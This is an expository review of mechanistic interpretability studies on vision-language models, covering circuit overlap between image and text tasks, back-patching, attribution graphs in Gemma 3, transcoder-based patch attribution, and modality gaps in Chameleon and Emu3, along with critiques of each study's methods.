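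On average, text circuits contained 7% of the model's components and picture circuits 15%, although the sizes listed for the individual tasks average about 5% and 13%. Nikankin and colleagues expected picture circuits to be larger because an image takes up more positions than text, and the same head at two positions counts as two components.

### How much the circuits overlap

To compare two circuits, Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of components they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. Because large circuits share some components by chance, they subtracted the overlap of random circuits of the same sizes:

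normalised overlap = (IoU − random IoU) / (1 − random IoU)

Suppose a model has 1,000 components, each circuit has 100, and they share 40. The IoU is 40/160 = 0.25. Two random circuits of this size would share about 10, for an IoU of 10/190, or about 0.05. The normalised overlap is therefore about 0.21.

The comparison also requires matching positions between the two versions. This is simple for the query, which has almost the same words in both. But no single image patch corresponds to the word "banana", since a banana in a picture may cover several patches and share them with other objects. Nikankin and colleagues therefore ignored position within the data and compared only which heads and neurons the two circuits used there.

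The normalised overlap was close to zero at data positions, 12% at query positions and 38% at the answer position, and it averaged 18% overall. Nikankin and colleagues describe the 18% as the proportion of components shared, but an IoU is lower than that proportion. If two circuits of equal size share 30% of their components, their IoU is 0.3/1.7, or about 0.18.

Unequal circuit sizes also limit the score. Even if a text circuit with 7% of the components lay entirely inside a picture circuit with 15%, the IoU would be only 7/15, or 0.47. Subtracting the random overlap doesn't remove this limit. The size difference is unlikely to explain the near-zero result at data positions, but it could make the overlap elsewhere look smaller than it is.

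Even circuits for two text tasks can have little overlap, depending on which units are compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different text tasks in several language models. In the Gemma 2 models, one search method gave overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 when the units were large components. When the units were individual neurons, the overlap in all the models was at most 0.19, except between two closely related tasks. Nikankin and colleagues averaged the results for heads and neurons, so part of their low figure may come from counting neurons individually.

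Changing the wording or difficulty of a text task can also change its circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two names and sentences with three. Each variant's circuit was also faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. But *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two ways of prompting for the same task shared 73% of a certain class of attention heads. These studies use different units and measures, so none of their figures can serve directly as a baseline for the 18%. Applying Nikankin and colleagues' method to two text versions of each task would give a better baseline.

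### Swapping parts of the circuits

Two circuits can contain different components and still do the same job. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues exchanged one part of the text circuit with the corresponding part of the picture circuit. For the query part, the score was

½ [F(text data, picture query, text answer; on text) + F(picture data, text query, picture answer; on pictures)]

where F is the faithfulness of the mixed circuit. They set the scale so that 0 meant no better than inserting random components and 1 meant as good as the original circuit. If the original circuit's faithfulness is 0.82, a random replacement gives 0.30 and the swapped circuit gives 0.77, the score is 0.47/0.52, or about 0.90.

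The swap changes only which components keep working normally. It doesn't insert a picture's activations into a text prompt, so a high score means the components selected for one modality are also sufficient for the other.

Swapping the query or answer parts between modalities had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data parts reduced it to the random level. Although the components at query positions overlapped by only 12%, either set worked for both modalities. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components do similar work at these positions, which is a form of redundancy. GPT-2's backup name movers show that such redundancy is possible.

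Alternatively, the few components that the two query circuits share may account for most of the faithfulness, while the others contribute little. A researcher could test this by repeating the swap using only components that don't appear in the original circuit. If faithfulness stayed high, redundancy would be the better explanation.

The data result is also open to interpretation. Nikankin and colleagues say that the data parts implement completely different functions, but the test establishes only that the components for words aren't sufficient for image tokens, and vice versa. The swap could also fail if both parts performed the same function, such as identifying bananas, but each from a different kind of vector.

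### What the question tokens carry

The swap test treats the question as one part of the circuit, but the question's tokens may play different roles in different tasks. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used pictures of coloured shapes and photographs to examine how information gets from the image to the last token in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. For questions about left and right, they flipped the photographs horizontally, which is about as close as a photograph can come to a swapped word. The flip changes the answer and keeps the objects and lighting the same, but it also changes every object's position.

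They patched the image tokens, the question tokens or the last token. When the task was to name an object, patching the question tokens had no effect in any layer, so the last token must have read the information directly from the image tokens. For spatial relations, the information moved into the question tokens in the middle layers, and patching the image tokens in later layers no longer affected the answer.

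Salazar and colleagues then patched the question tokens in every layer, so that they carried information from one picture while the image tokens carried information from the other. On photographs, their main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, gave the answer that matched the question tokens' picture in 91% of cases for spatial relations but only 3% for object recognition. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar result for colour. When the pictures showed a blue banana and a yellow one, patching only the text tokens changed 0 to 2% of answers in nine models, while the image tokens accounted for most of the effect.

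Small changes to a task could change which tokens a model relied on. Adding a list of possible answers to the prompt made object recognition depend partly on the question tokens. Locating an object depended on the image tokens for simple shapes but mainly on the question tokens for photographs. A circuit for "spatial questions about images" may therefore apply only to pictures and prompts like those used to find it.

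### Moving later activations to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues next asked whether the data positions could explain why the models did worse on pictures. In each layer, they compared every image token with the most similar token in the matching text prompt. Similarity rose slowly with depth. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' suggestion that image tokens may come to resemble text too late for the model to make full use of them.

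To test this idea, Nikankin and colleagues used back-patching. They ran the model on a picture, recorded the image tokens' activations in a later layer, and ran the model again with those activations inserted into an earlier layer. The remaining layers then started with image tokens that were more similar to text. In some runs they moved activations from three or five neighbouring layers at once. The method needed no training and changed no weights.

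Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. The gains were very uneven. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points on sentiment, and without that result the average gain would be about 3.7. On factual recall, where its gap was 38 points, Pixtral improved by only 2.4.

Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one for each model and task. Picking the best of many settings usually produces some gain by chance if the same questions are used to choose the setting and measure the gain. The sentiment task had only 245 pictures, so Qwen's gain of 2.1 points represents about five more correct answers. The results on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about images, are more convincing. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points for Qwen, 4.0 for Pixtral and 4.6 for Gemma,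 although these figures also followed a search over layers.

Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, because the image tokens pass through some layers twice. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the data tokens in the text prompts, which were already text. The gains were smaller than those for pictures in about 79% of cases. But the control is less informative where the model had almost no room to improve. Qwen and Gemma already answered 99% of the text arithmetic questions correctly, and all three models scored at least 97% on text sentiment.

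Factual recall was an exception to the general pattern. For Qwen and Gemma, back-patching pictures helped less than the text control did in over half the settings. Repeating back-patching after the first round lowered accuracy in nearly every case. Back-patching seems to make image tokens more useful for some tasks, but the evidence that it does so by making them more like text is still indirect.

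### Answers longer than one word

Nikankin and colleagues compared pictures and text only on simple tasks with one-word answers. When an answer spanned several tokens, as some numbers do, they measured only the first token. They discarded text prompts that didn't fit the templates, and they avoided harder visual reasoning because the models were wrong too often for a circuit to be worth studying.

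A caption, by contrast, has many tokens, and a small change to each one can make the whole caption far less probable. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, deal with this by averaging over the length of the answer. They block attention from one group of tokens to another in nine neighbouring layers and measure

change = 100 × [(p̂₁p̂₂…p̂_L)^(1/L) − (p₁p₂…p_L)^(1/L)] / (p₁p₂…p_L)^(1/L)

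where L is the number of tokens in the answer, pᵢ is the original probability of token i, and p̂ᵢ is its probability with attention blocked. If every token in a 125-token answer becomes 5% less probable, the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.8%, but this measure gives a change of −5%.

Saporita and colleagues applied it to LLaVA 1.5, Llama 3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL. While the models wrote captions, the last token kept using the image directly, even after image information had reached the other text tokens. On questions about charts, the models used the image while writing out their reasoning. Once that reasoning was part of the prompt, blocking attention from the text to the image had much less effect on the final answer. One would expect this if the written steps already contained the information needed from the chart.

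The method also measures how much individual words depend on the image. In LLaVA's captions, blocking attention from text tokens to image tokens made "near" 55% less likely but "of" only 2% less likely. Saporita and colleagues conclude that words for relationships and context depend on the image, while grammatical words mostly follow from the surrounding text.

Their own results don't fit this division neatly. The largest fall in LLaVA's captions was for "that", at 82%, while "food" fell by only 1% because it usually followed phrases such as "a plate of". The measure probably reflects how predictable a word is from the preceding text as well as what it means. The analysis also covers only the most frequent words, so it probably leaves out many names of objects.

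Models can also compensate when attention is blocked. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route from the image to the last token, the models used the question tokens instead and still answered correctly. A small effect in *FG-TRACER* therefore doesn't show that a route is normally unused. *FG-TRACER* follows information between groups of tokens, so it doesn't yield a circuit, but it does show how researchers could measure an intervention's effect on a whole sentence.

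### Spatial reasoning without a picture

All these experiments compare how a model handles pictures and text. Training on pictures might also change how it handles text when there is no picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested this by removing a direction that separates text from images:

v = (average text vector − average image vector), scaled to length one

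h ← h − α(h·v)v

Here h is an activation, and α = 1 removes the direction completely. All the test questions were in text. Some required the model to follow movements on a grid, while others involved only logical rules.

In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text from the start, removing the direction in one layer lowered accuracy on the grid task by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6 points. In a related test over several layers, none of 101 random directions had as large an effect. Chameleon therefore seems to use something along this direction for spatial reasoning in text.

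It is less certain that Chameleon learned this from pictures. Zhang and colleagues removed the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of similar design, and accuracy on the grid task fell by only 2 points. They take this as evidence that multimodal training introduced the effect. But Chameleon and LLaMA learned their weights separately, so a direction that represents something in one model need not represent anything in the other. Removing almost any Chameleon direction from LLaMA would probably have little effect.

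The Qwen models allow a better comparison because Qwen2.5-VL builds on the text model Qwen2.5. When Zhang and colleagues removed the direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, performance fell 18.5 points more on the spatial task than on the logic task. The text model therefore already used this direction for spatial reasoning before any training on images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training strengthened an existing structure in the Qwen family and made it more specific to spatial tasks.

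The effect also varies between models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction barely changed accuracy on the grid task, so the evidence for that model comes from other tasks. In Chameleon-30B, removing the direction had no selective effect until the researchers recalculated it from real images. In BAGEL, which both reads and generates images, the intervention also lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 53.6 points, so it affected more than spatial reasoning. Zhang and colleagues haven't identified the components that write to or read from the direction, and they don't claim that the models form an internal picture of the grid.

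## Attribution graphs in Gemma 3, a model that reads images

Nikankin and colleagues found largely separate circuits for pictures and text. These circuits were sets of attention heads and neurons without labels, so they showed which parts of a model help to count bananas in a picture, but not which concepts the model forms before answering "three". An attribution graph could show those concepts because its nodes are labelled features. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) computed such graphs for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, which they describe as the first circuit tracing in a vision–language model.

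### From words to image tokens

Yang and colleagues kept the edge formula, the fixed attention patterns and the error nodes from the work on Haiku, but trained a separate transcoder for each of the decoder's 34 MLP layers instead of a single cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder had 163,840 features, and only the 48 most active at a given token kept their values.

Yang and colleagues had to change the training data. They used 144,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens, 144,000 captioned photographs from ImageNet, and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Images appeared in 60% of the examples, but each image supplies only 256 tokens, so image tokens probably made up less than a sixth of the total.

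To measure the fit, the researchers divided each transcoder's mean squared error by the variance of the MLP layer's output. This fraction of unexplained variance was lower in every layer for transcoders trained on the mixture than for those trained on text alone, and the gap was widest in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that images make the representations easier to explain. However, they tested each transcoder on the kind of data it was trained on, so the gap may arise because neighbouring patches of sky are easier to reconstruct than words. The comparison also doesn't show how well a text-only transcoder would work on images, which one would need to know before reusing it there.

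Attention also works differently in Gemma 3, where image tokens can attend to later image tokens as well as earlier ones. Yang and colleagues extended the *circuit-tracer* library to allow for this, so an edge can run from a patch at the bottom right of a picture to one at the top left. The graph still has no loops because information always passes from earlier layers to later ones.

The hardest change to attribution graphs was at the input, where a path may start at an image token instead of a readable word. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, Gemma 3's 256 image tokens form a 16 by 16 grid. Each token corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, but the encoder mixes information between patches, so the token may represent something outside its square.

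To find out where a token's information came from, Yang and colleagues computed attention maps for the last few layers of the encoder. They averaged the weights of the most focused attention heads in each layer, accounted for the part of each vector that attention leaves unchanged, and multiplied the results across layers. For example, if a token takes half its weight from patch A in the last layer, and patch A took half its weight from patch B one layer earlier, a quarter of the token's map falls on patch B.

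These maps are a weak guide to what a feature means. Each map belongs to a token, so all the features active on that token share it. If features for fur and for animals are both active on the same token, the person labelling them sees the same highlighted region for both and can tell them apart only by looking at more images. Yang and colleagues also found that the maps sometimes missed the relevant part of the picture.

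### Why image features cost more to label

Yang and colleagues report these costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training all the transcoders | About 60 hours on eight H100s |
| Computing one attribution graph | 20 minutes on one H100 |
| Collecting examples for about 1,000 features in one graph | 20 H100-hours |
| Computing attention maps for 28,000 images | 2 hours on one H100, plus about 2 terabytes of storage |

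Training the transcoders took 480 H100-hours, which doesn't seem unusually high compared with a text model. It is about 3.5 times what Draye and colleagues used for a language model roughly a quarter of the size, though they trained a different kind of transcoder. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes ready-made autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3, which could make this training unnecessary if they also reconstruct image activations well.

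Labelling is the larger obstacle because it has to be repeated for each new graph. Labelling 24 graphs with no features in common would take as many GPU hours as training all the transcoders, not counting the time needed to look at the examples.

Images take more compute than text to provide the same number of useful examples, because each image token adds little. For text, one token and the words around it are often enough to explain why a feature is active, so a passage of 2,048 tokens can provide up to 2,048 useful examples. Eight images have the same number of tokens, but most of those tokens may show more of the same wall, sky or fur. The supplement to *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* estimates that, in unfavourable cases, all 256 tokens of an image explain no more than a single text token does, so eight images would provide only eight examples. The image encoder also has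 to process every image.

To save time, Yang and colleagues collected examples only for the features in the graph under study. They drew these examples from 28,000 images and 10,000 text passages, then added 20 to 100 pictures related to the image they were tracing. For a graph about a sea otter, adding 30 pictures of sea otters made the features much easier to interpret.

This shortcut could mislead the person choosing the labels. If most of the pictures on the screen show sea otters, a feature for wet fur will look like a feature for sea otters. Pictures of beavers and wet dogs would be a better test. Dunefsky and colleagues guarded against a similar mistake in GPT-2 by interpreting features before looking at any examples, but their method relied on reading word embeddings at the input.

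### Planets, digits and a six-fingered hand

Yang and colleagues report that features combining visual and semantic content appear only from about layer 20. In the graph for a picture of Mars, features for the appearance of a planet lead to more specific ones and finally to a feature for both the look of Mars and the word "Mars". The layer 20 figure roughly agrees with the finding by Venhoff and colleagues that image tokens in another model came to resemble text around layer 18 of 26. But Yang and colleagues don't count the features of each kind in each layer. Their graph for an addition problem contains features for numerals in lower layers, and they acknowledge in the supplement that visual and semantic content may combine earlier for simple concepts. A printed digit is also an unusual picture because it is already a written symbol.

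The addition problem was an image of an unfinished sum such as 1 + 2. In the middle layers, Yang and colleagues found features for ranges of digits and for the numeral 3, which wasn't in the picture. They concluded that Gemma appears to do part of the calculation visually. In the supplement, they instead propose that a group of semantic features for mathematical operations, higher in the network, does the addition. Both could be true, but the graph isn't enough to settle the question. The researchers say they find it hard to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result, so an active "3" feature might mean only that Gemma had already found the answer.

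In the most interesting case, Gemma answered five when given an image of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". The logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as 1 and 7. The graph contained a direct path from the image through a feature that combines the visual concept of a hand with the number five. This suggests that Gemma recognised a hand and produced the usual number of fingers without counting.

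The reason the sixth finger had no effect is less clear. The main paper claims that stronger features for hands suppressed features for 6, but the supplement reports that the researchers found no feature for six, or for six objects, in the graph. An attribution graph contains only active features, so a missing feature is poor evidence of suppression. The encoder may never have passed on information about the sixth finger, or may have passed it on in a form that the transcoders failed to capture. The supplement leans towards the first explanation. One could test it by training a linear classifier to distinguish five-fingered from six-fingered hands using only the image tokens, since success would show that the information had reached the decoder.

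Other graphs contained associations that nobody had asked about. The picture of Mars activated features for rockets and space shuttles. The sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, one for other animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs, and one for the Pacific coastline from California to Japan. Yang and colleagues interpret the associations of Mars with spacecraft and of sea otters with sea lions as signs of a purely visual space inside the language model. That seems premature, because planets and rockets also appear together in captions. Sea otters and sea lions look alike, but they are also both marine mammals. Stronger evidence would be an association between two things that look similar but have little else in common.

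### Swapping Mars for Earth

To test whether such features affect the answer, Yang and colleagues built attribution graphs for the prompt "This is the planet", first with a picture of Mars and then with a picture of Earth. Using the Mars picture as input, they suppressed its visual features in the middle layers and activated those from the Earth graph. Later features and the final output changed to concepts related to Earth.

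The experiment closely follows the swap of Texas for California in Haiku, and it has the same advantage over switching features off. But Lindsey and colleagues made their swap in the original model, while Yang and colleagues used a version of Gemma whose MLP layers they had replaced with transcoders, and judged the effects by inspection. The result is good evidence that these features control which planet the replacement model identifies. Adding the same changes to the original Gemma's residual stream would test whether the features have that effect in the original model too. Repeating the swap for many pairs of pictures, with randomly chosen features as a control, would show how often it works.

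The circuits also depend on human judgement. Yang and colleagues grouped features by hand and added up the edges between groups. They often found many near-duplicate visual features, which they attribute partly to having a separate transcoder for each layer. If five layers each had a feature for a red planet, one person might draw them as a single step and another as a chain of five, so the same graph would produce two very different-looking circuits. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the manual work made quantitative evaluation difficult. A simple start would be to give several people the same graph and measure how well their groupings agree.

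### The part before the graph

These graphs include none of the computation in Gemma's image encoder, which has about 417 million parameters. If Yang and colleagues had also traced the encoder, they might have been able to say where the model lost information about the sixth finger.

Other researchers have begun to apply transcoders to image encoders. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two CLIP encoders. The transcoders usually explained 89–95% of the variance in the encoders' MLP outputs, and they could replace MLP layers without hurting image classification, especially in later layers. They could do this in every layer if they replaced the MLP outputs only at the summary token, which CLIP uses for classification. The summary-token result is less useful for Gemma because its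 decoder receives vectors for the image patches.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) labels the transcoder features in an image model's circuit with concrete concepts. It keeps 1,024 active features per token, compared with 48 in Yang and colleagues' decoder. *Prisma* (2025) similarly reports that sparse autoencoders for a CLIP encoder need over 500 active features per patch, while those for GPT-2 small use 12 to 74 per token. It suggests that images may contain more information per token, or that training methods designed for text may not suit images.

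A graph could in principle continue from the encoder into the decoder, with edges computed through the averaging and linear projection between them. But the graph would be much larger, because the encoder has 16 patches for every image token and might need hundreds of active features for each patch.

### Removing the patches that matter

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) tried to make circuit tracing in the same version of Gemma 3 more measurable. They trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders with 40,960 features per layer, first on 200 million tokens of text and then on 300 million tokens of images and text together. On one A100, an older graphics processor, training took about seven hours per layer, or roughly 240 hours for all 34 layers.

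They also tested how many features should be active at once. The transcoders left 5.1% of the variance unexplained with 32 active features, 4.9% with 64 or 128, and 5.4% with 256. So Yang and colleagues' limit of 48 seems reasonable on average, although an average over text and images could hide a poor fit on image tokens.

Their main experiment asked which parts of a photograph lead Gemma to write a particular word in its caption. They scored each patch by adding up, over features and layers,

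fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

where fᵢ is a feature's activation at that patch, dᵢ is its decoder vector, and g is the gradient of the word's logit with respect to the MLP layer's output. They then removed the ten highest-scoring patches and measured how much the word's probability fell. In the captions they show, removing the patches chosen by transcoders lowered the probability more than removing those chosen by autoencoders. The chosen patches also matched the word better.

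Damianos and colleagues conclude that transcoders are more faithful because they imitate what a layer does instead of describing its output. But they show individual examples without an average over the test images, so a reader can't tell how often transcoders did better.

If a patch's score is a plain sum over features, the two methods should rank the patches almost identically. The sum of fᵢdᵢ over all features is the reconstructed MLP output, apart from a constant. Damianos and colleagues trained both methods to reconstruct that same output, leaving 4.9% of the variance unexplained for transcoders and 4.8% for autoencoders. Any large difference in the rankings would have to come from the constants, the remaining errors or the way the researchers combined the contributions, none of which has much to do with whether a method describes a layer's computation.

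As a control, the researchers paired questions that need no picture, such as "What is 20 + 30?", with unrelated photographs. The ten highest-scoring patches had no clear connection to the answer, and removing them hardly changed its probability. It is reassuring that Gemma ignored the irrelevant pictures, but this is little evidence that the scores are accurate, because removing any ten patches should have had little effect on a question about addition. The graphs are more informative here because they contained few connections between the image tokens and the answer. A harder control would use questions about a small object next to a large, eye-catching one and check whether the scores favour the patches showing the small object.

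### Hallucinations and the shape of a graph

Damianos and colleagues then tested whether the shape of a graph could reveal that an answer was hallucinated. They had Gemma answer questions about images and used annotations from GPT-5 to sort 150 answers into 50 correct and 100 hallucinated. For each answer, they calculated five numbers from its graph, including the average path length and how far apart the connected positions were in the token sequence.

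The differences were small. Connected positions were 69.6 tokens apart on average for correct answers and 64.5 for hallucinated ones. The most active feature accounted for 5.0% of total activation in correct answers and 5.3% in hallucinated ones. A simple classifier using all five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it would score a hallucinated answer above a correct one in about 68% of randomly chosen pairs. Guessing should give 0.5, but the paper's random baseline scored 0.55, which shows how noisy results from 150 answers can be.

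The length of the question or answer might also explain the classifier's results. The distance between tokens was the most influential of the five numbers, and it could depend partly on that length. The researchers don't compare their classifier with one that uses only length. They call the results preliminary and don't claim that the classifier rivals detectors based on the model's output.

Damianos and colleagues also found that only four of the 40,960 features in a layer were specific to a single token, whereas about half were active on 21 to 100 different tokens. They treat this as evidence that the features aren't monosemantic. The test is too strict, because a good feature for animals should be active on "dog", "puppy" and "horse". The 45 features that were active on all 2,413 tokens are harder to defend as concepts.

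Yang et al. and Damianos et al. both studied only Gemma 3, so some of their findings may be due to its particular encoder or its two-way attention among image tokens.

### Do sets of features add up?

Changing two groups of features at once may not combine their effects in the model, even though it does in the graph, which is linear between features. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports a case in which the effects did not combine.

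Zhou trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B, another adapter model, and tested the model on simple pictures of coloured shapes. One set of features distinguished a particular kind of reasoning task from others, and a second set distinguished complex reasoning from plain captioning. Strengthening the first set raised accuracy on the test questions by 0.37 percentage points, while intervening on both sets lowered it by 1.71 points. On NLVR2, a standard test that asks whether a sentence is true of two images, strengthening the first set raised accuracy by 2.54 points and intervening on both lowered it by 6.29.

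Zhou attributes the drop to interference, since the two sets push activations in partly opposite directions. But the comparison changes something else as well. The formula for the intervention is

h′ = h + Σ (λ − 1)zⱼfⱼ

where zⱼ is the activation of feature j, fⱼ is its direction, and λ is the scale. For the first set, λ was 2, which doubles each feature. For the combined sets it was 0.5, which halves each one. Zhou chose these values to make the two changes about equally large, but they go in opposite directions. If the features are useful, halving them should reduce accuracy without any interference at all.

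The formula also may not describe what the experiment did. A scale of 1 should leave the activations unchanged, yet at layer 10 it lowered accuracy by 16 points. The intervention may also have replaced the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which could explain the drop.

Two problems with the controls weaken the claim further. Zhou never reports the effect of the second set alone, so there is no evidence that it was useful. And when Zhou shuffled which features belonged to which set, the combined intervention still changed 14.7% of the answers, the same share as with the real sets. Feature sets may well interfere with each other in models that read images, but showing this would require strengthening each set alone and then both together, all at the same scale.

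### Correlations in place of circuits

Given the cost of labelling features and grouping them by hand, some researchers have settled for a coarser description. He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, measured which neurons rise and fall together. For a given image and question, the link between neurons i and j in a layer is

Wᵢⱼ = correlation between the activations of i and j across all the tokens

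The approach comes from work on language models. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) also includes a first trial on LLaVA.

A researcher can calculate these correlations from one run of the model, without training transcoders or naming any features. The researchers kept only the strongest links in each layer and trained a small network to predict the answer from them. They tested three models, using one graphics processor for all the experiments. For counting objects in computer-generated scenes, accuracy was 99% for InternVL3-1B, 96% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 68% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On harder benchmarks it was often close to 30%, and a simple linear classifier sometimes did better. These figures are probably somewhat too high because the researchers reported the best test result from any point in training.

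The correlations also helped identify hallucinated answers, with 79–91% accuracy. This isn't directly comparable with the AUC of 0.68 that Damianos and colleagues obtained, because He and colleagues supplied the answers, half of them wrong, instead of having the models write them. Their network had to detect a mismatch between an answer and a picture, which may be easier than detecting the model's own mistakes. They also checked length alone, which reached 63–64% accuracy for two of the models, so the graph measures in Gemma need the same check.

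To test causation, He and colleagues set the most strongly connected 1% of neurons in a layer to zero. This reduced accuracy more than zeroing the same number of neurons chosen at random or by largest activation. The strongly connected neurons therefore affect the answer, at least in the layers tested.

He and colleagues describe their approach as "more tractable than full circuit recovery", which it clearly is, but they caution that these graphs are not literal wiring diagrams. Two neurons can be correlated because a third drives both, and the links have no direction. The neurons also seem to be coordinates of the residual stream, which has no natural axes, so choosing different axes could change which neurons are highly connected. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, small changes to five highly connected neurons in the first layer reduced accuracy on questions about colour and counting, but the correlations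 don't show what any of the five represents.

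## Chameleon and Emu3, trained on images and text from the start

Gemma 3 and other adapter models begin as a separate image encoder and language model, which is probably why they process images and text partly by different means. Native models such as Chameleon and Emu3 might be simpler to explain, because each is a single transformer trained from random weights to predict both text tokens and discrete image tokens. If this training leads the model to process images and text in the same way, one set of concepts and one circuit per task might be enough for both.

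Some researchers expect such a merger. *MoMa* (2024), which extends Chameleon's design, lists "a shared representation space for images and text" among its advantages. *Mind the Gap No More* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) goes further, claiming that a model with one vocabulary for all modalities has no modality gap in any layer. It names Chameleon and Emu3 as examples of such models.

Li and colleagues begin their argument with the embedding table. If the vectors for image tokens and text tokens come from the same distribution, the averages of the two groups get closer as the vocabulary grows. This condition holds for random starting weights, but training can move the groups apart. They also assume that each layer is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how much it can stretch distances but not how much it can shrink them. This assumption alone therefore gives little reason to expect adapter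 models to keep their initial gap. The experiments don't settle the question for images, because they use DNA sequences and text, and they add the DNA tokens to an already trained language model.

### Images and text in separate regions

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared Chameleon and Emu3 with four models built on pretrained language models. LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral produce only text, while Janus and VILA-U also generate images.

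Across 10,000 captioned photographs, the median cosine similarity between image and text vectors in the residual stream stayed below 0.10 in every layer of both sizes of Chameleon. The median started at about 0.2 in both Emu3 and LLaVA, but it fell to 0 in Emu3 and rose to 0.5 in LLaVA. The other three models showed a rise similar to LLaVA's.

They also grouped the vectors into clusters and calculated how well the clusters matched the modalities:

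homogeneity = 1 − H(modality | cluster) / H(modality)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is 1 if a vector's cluster always reveals its modality, and 0 if it reveals nothing. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 throughout, so no cluster contained both images and text. LLaVA's score fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6 in the late layers, but even 0.6 can reflect little mixing. With equal numbers of image and text vectors, the score would be 0.6 if every cluster were 92% one modality.

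Other work on such models has reported similar results. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model, trained in Chameleon's style on text, images and speech, in which the modalities occupied distinct regions across layers and at different stages of training. *TorchUMM* (2026), a codebase for evaluating models that both read and generate images, reports that unifying these abilities doesn't necessarily reduce the modality gap.

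Image and text vectors may share concepts even if they occupy separate regions. As in CLIP, a large component specific to each modality could hide the shared concepts. Subtracting each modality's average before comparing the vectors would have removed a constant offset, but Serra and colleagues don't report doing this.

The direction that separates the modalities, which Chameleon-7B seems to use for spatial reasoning in text, also matters in Emu3. When Zhang and colleagues halved the activations' component along it in an early layer and the final layer of Emu3, accuracy fell 20.8 percentage points more on spatial questions than on logical ones. In the Chameleon-7B layer where removing the direction did the most damage, it accounted for only 0.14% of the activations' squared length after the layer's average was subtracted.

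### The token after the image

Chameleon and Emu3 can caption photographs, so information must get from images to text even if the two stay apart inside the models. Serra and colleagues looked for tokens that text tokens attend to and that contain information about what the picture shows.

The experiment used 10,000 photographs of animals, each followed by "This animal is a". In Chameleon-7B, a special token that marks the end of the image received 40–50% of the text's attention to the image in layers 2 to 6, and at least 15–20% in the second half of the network. In Emu3, the equivalent token received more than 30–40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, its equivalent received less than 10% in the later layers, and most of the attention went to the ordinary image tokens.

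To see what a token's vector contained, the researchers found the 30 photographs with the most similar vectors at that position and calculated the proportion that showed the same kind of animal as the original. With 100 kinds of animal, chance would give about 1%. For the end-of-image token, the proportion rose above 40% in Chameleon-7B and 25% in Emu3. The ordinary image tokens contained some of this information in the early layers but gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA, the image tokens kept it, with a proportion above 40%.

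In Chameleon-7B, the last ordinary image token received 66–86% of the text's attention in the middle and late layers, but the nearest neighbours of its representation rarely came from images of the same animal. Choosing a token by attention alone would therefore have picked the wrong one. Attention heads often put weight on a position that contributes little to the output, so high attention justifies testing a token but doesn't show that it matters.

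### Blocking attention to the image

The test is attention knockout, which stops one group of tokens from attending to another by setting the attention weights that connect them to zero in every head. The rest of the model runs as usual. Suppose a text token's attention weights are 0.5 on the end-of-image token, 0.3 on the ordinary image tokens and 0.2 on earlier words. Blocking attention to the end-of-image token removes its contribution and leaves the others.

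Serra and colleagues blocked the text's attention either to the end-of-image token or to all the image tokens before it. In the second case, the end-of-image token could still attend to the image and pass information to the text. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and CIDEr scores, which measure how closely captions of COCO photographs match human ones. Each result comes from 2,000 examples.

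| Model | VQAv2, nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Other image tokens blocked | Captions, nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Other image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
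| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

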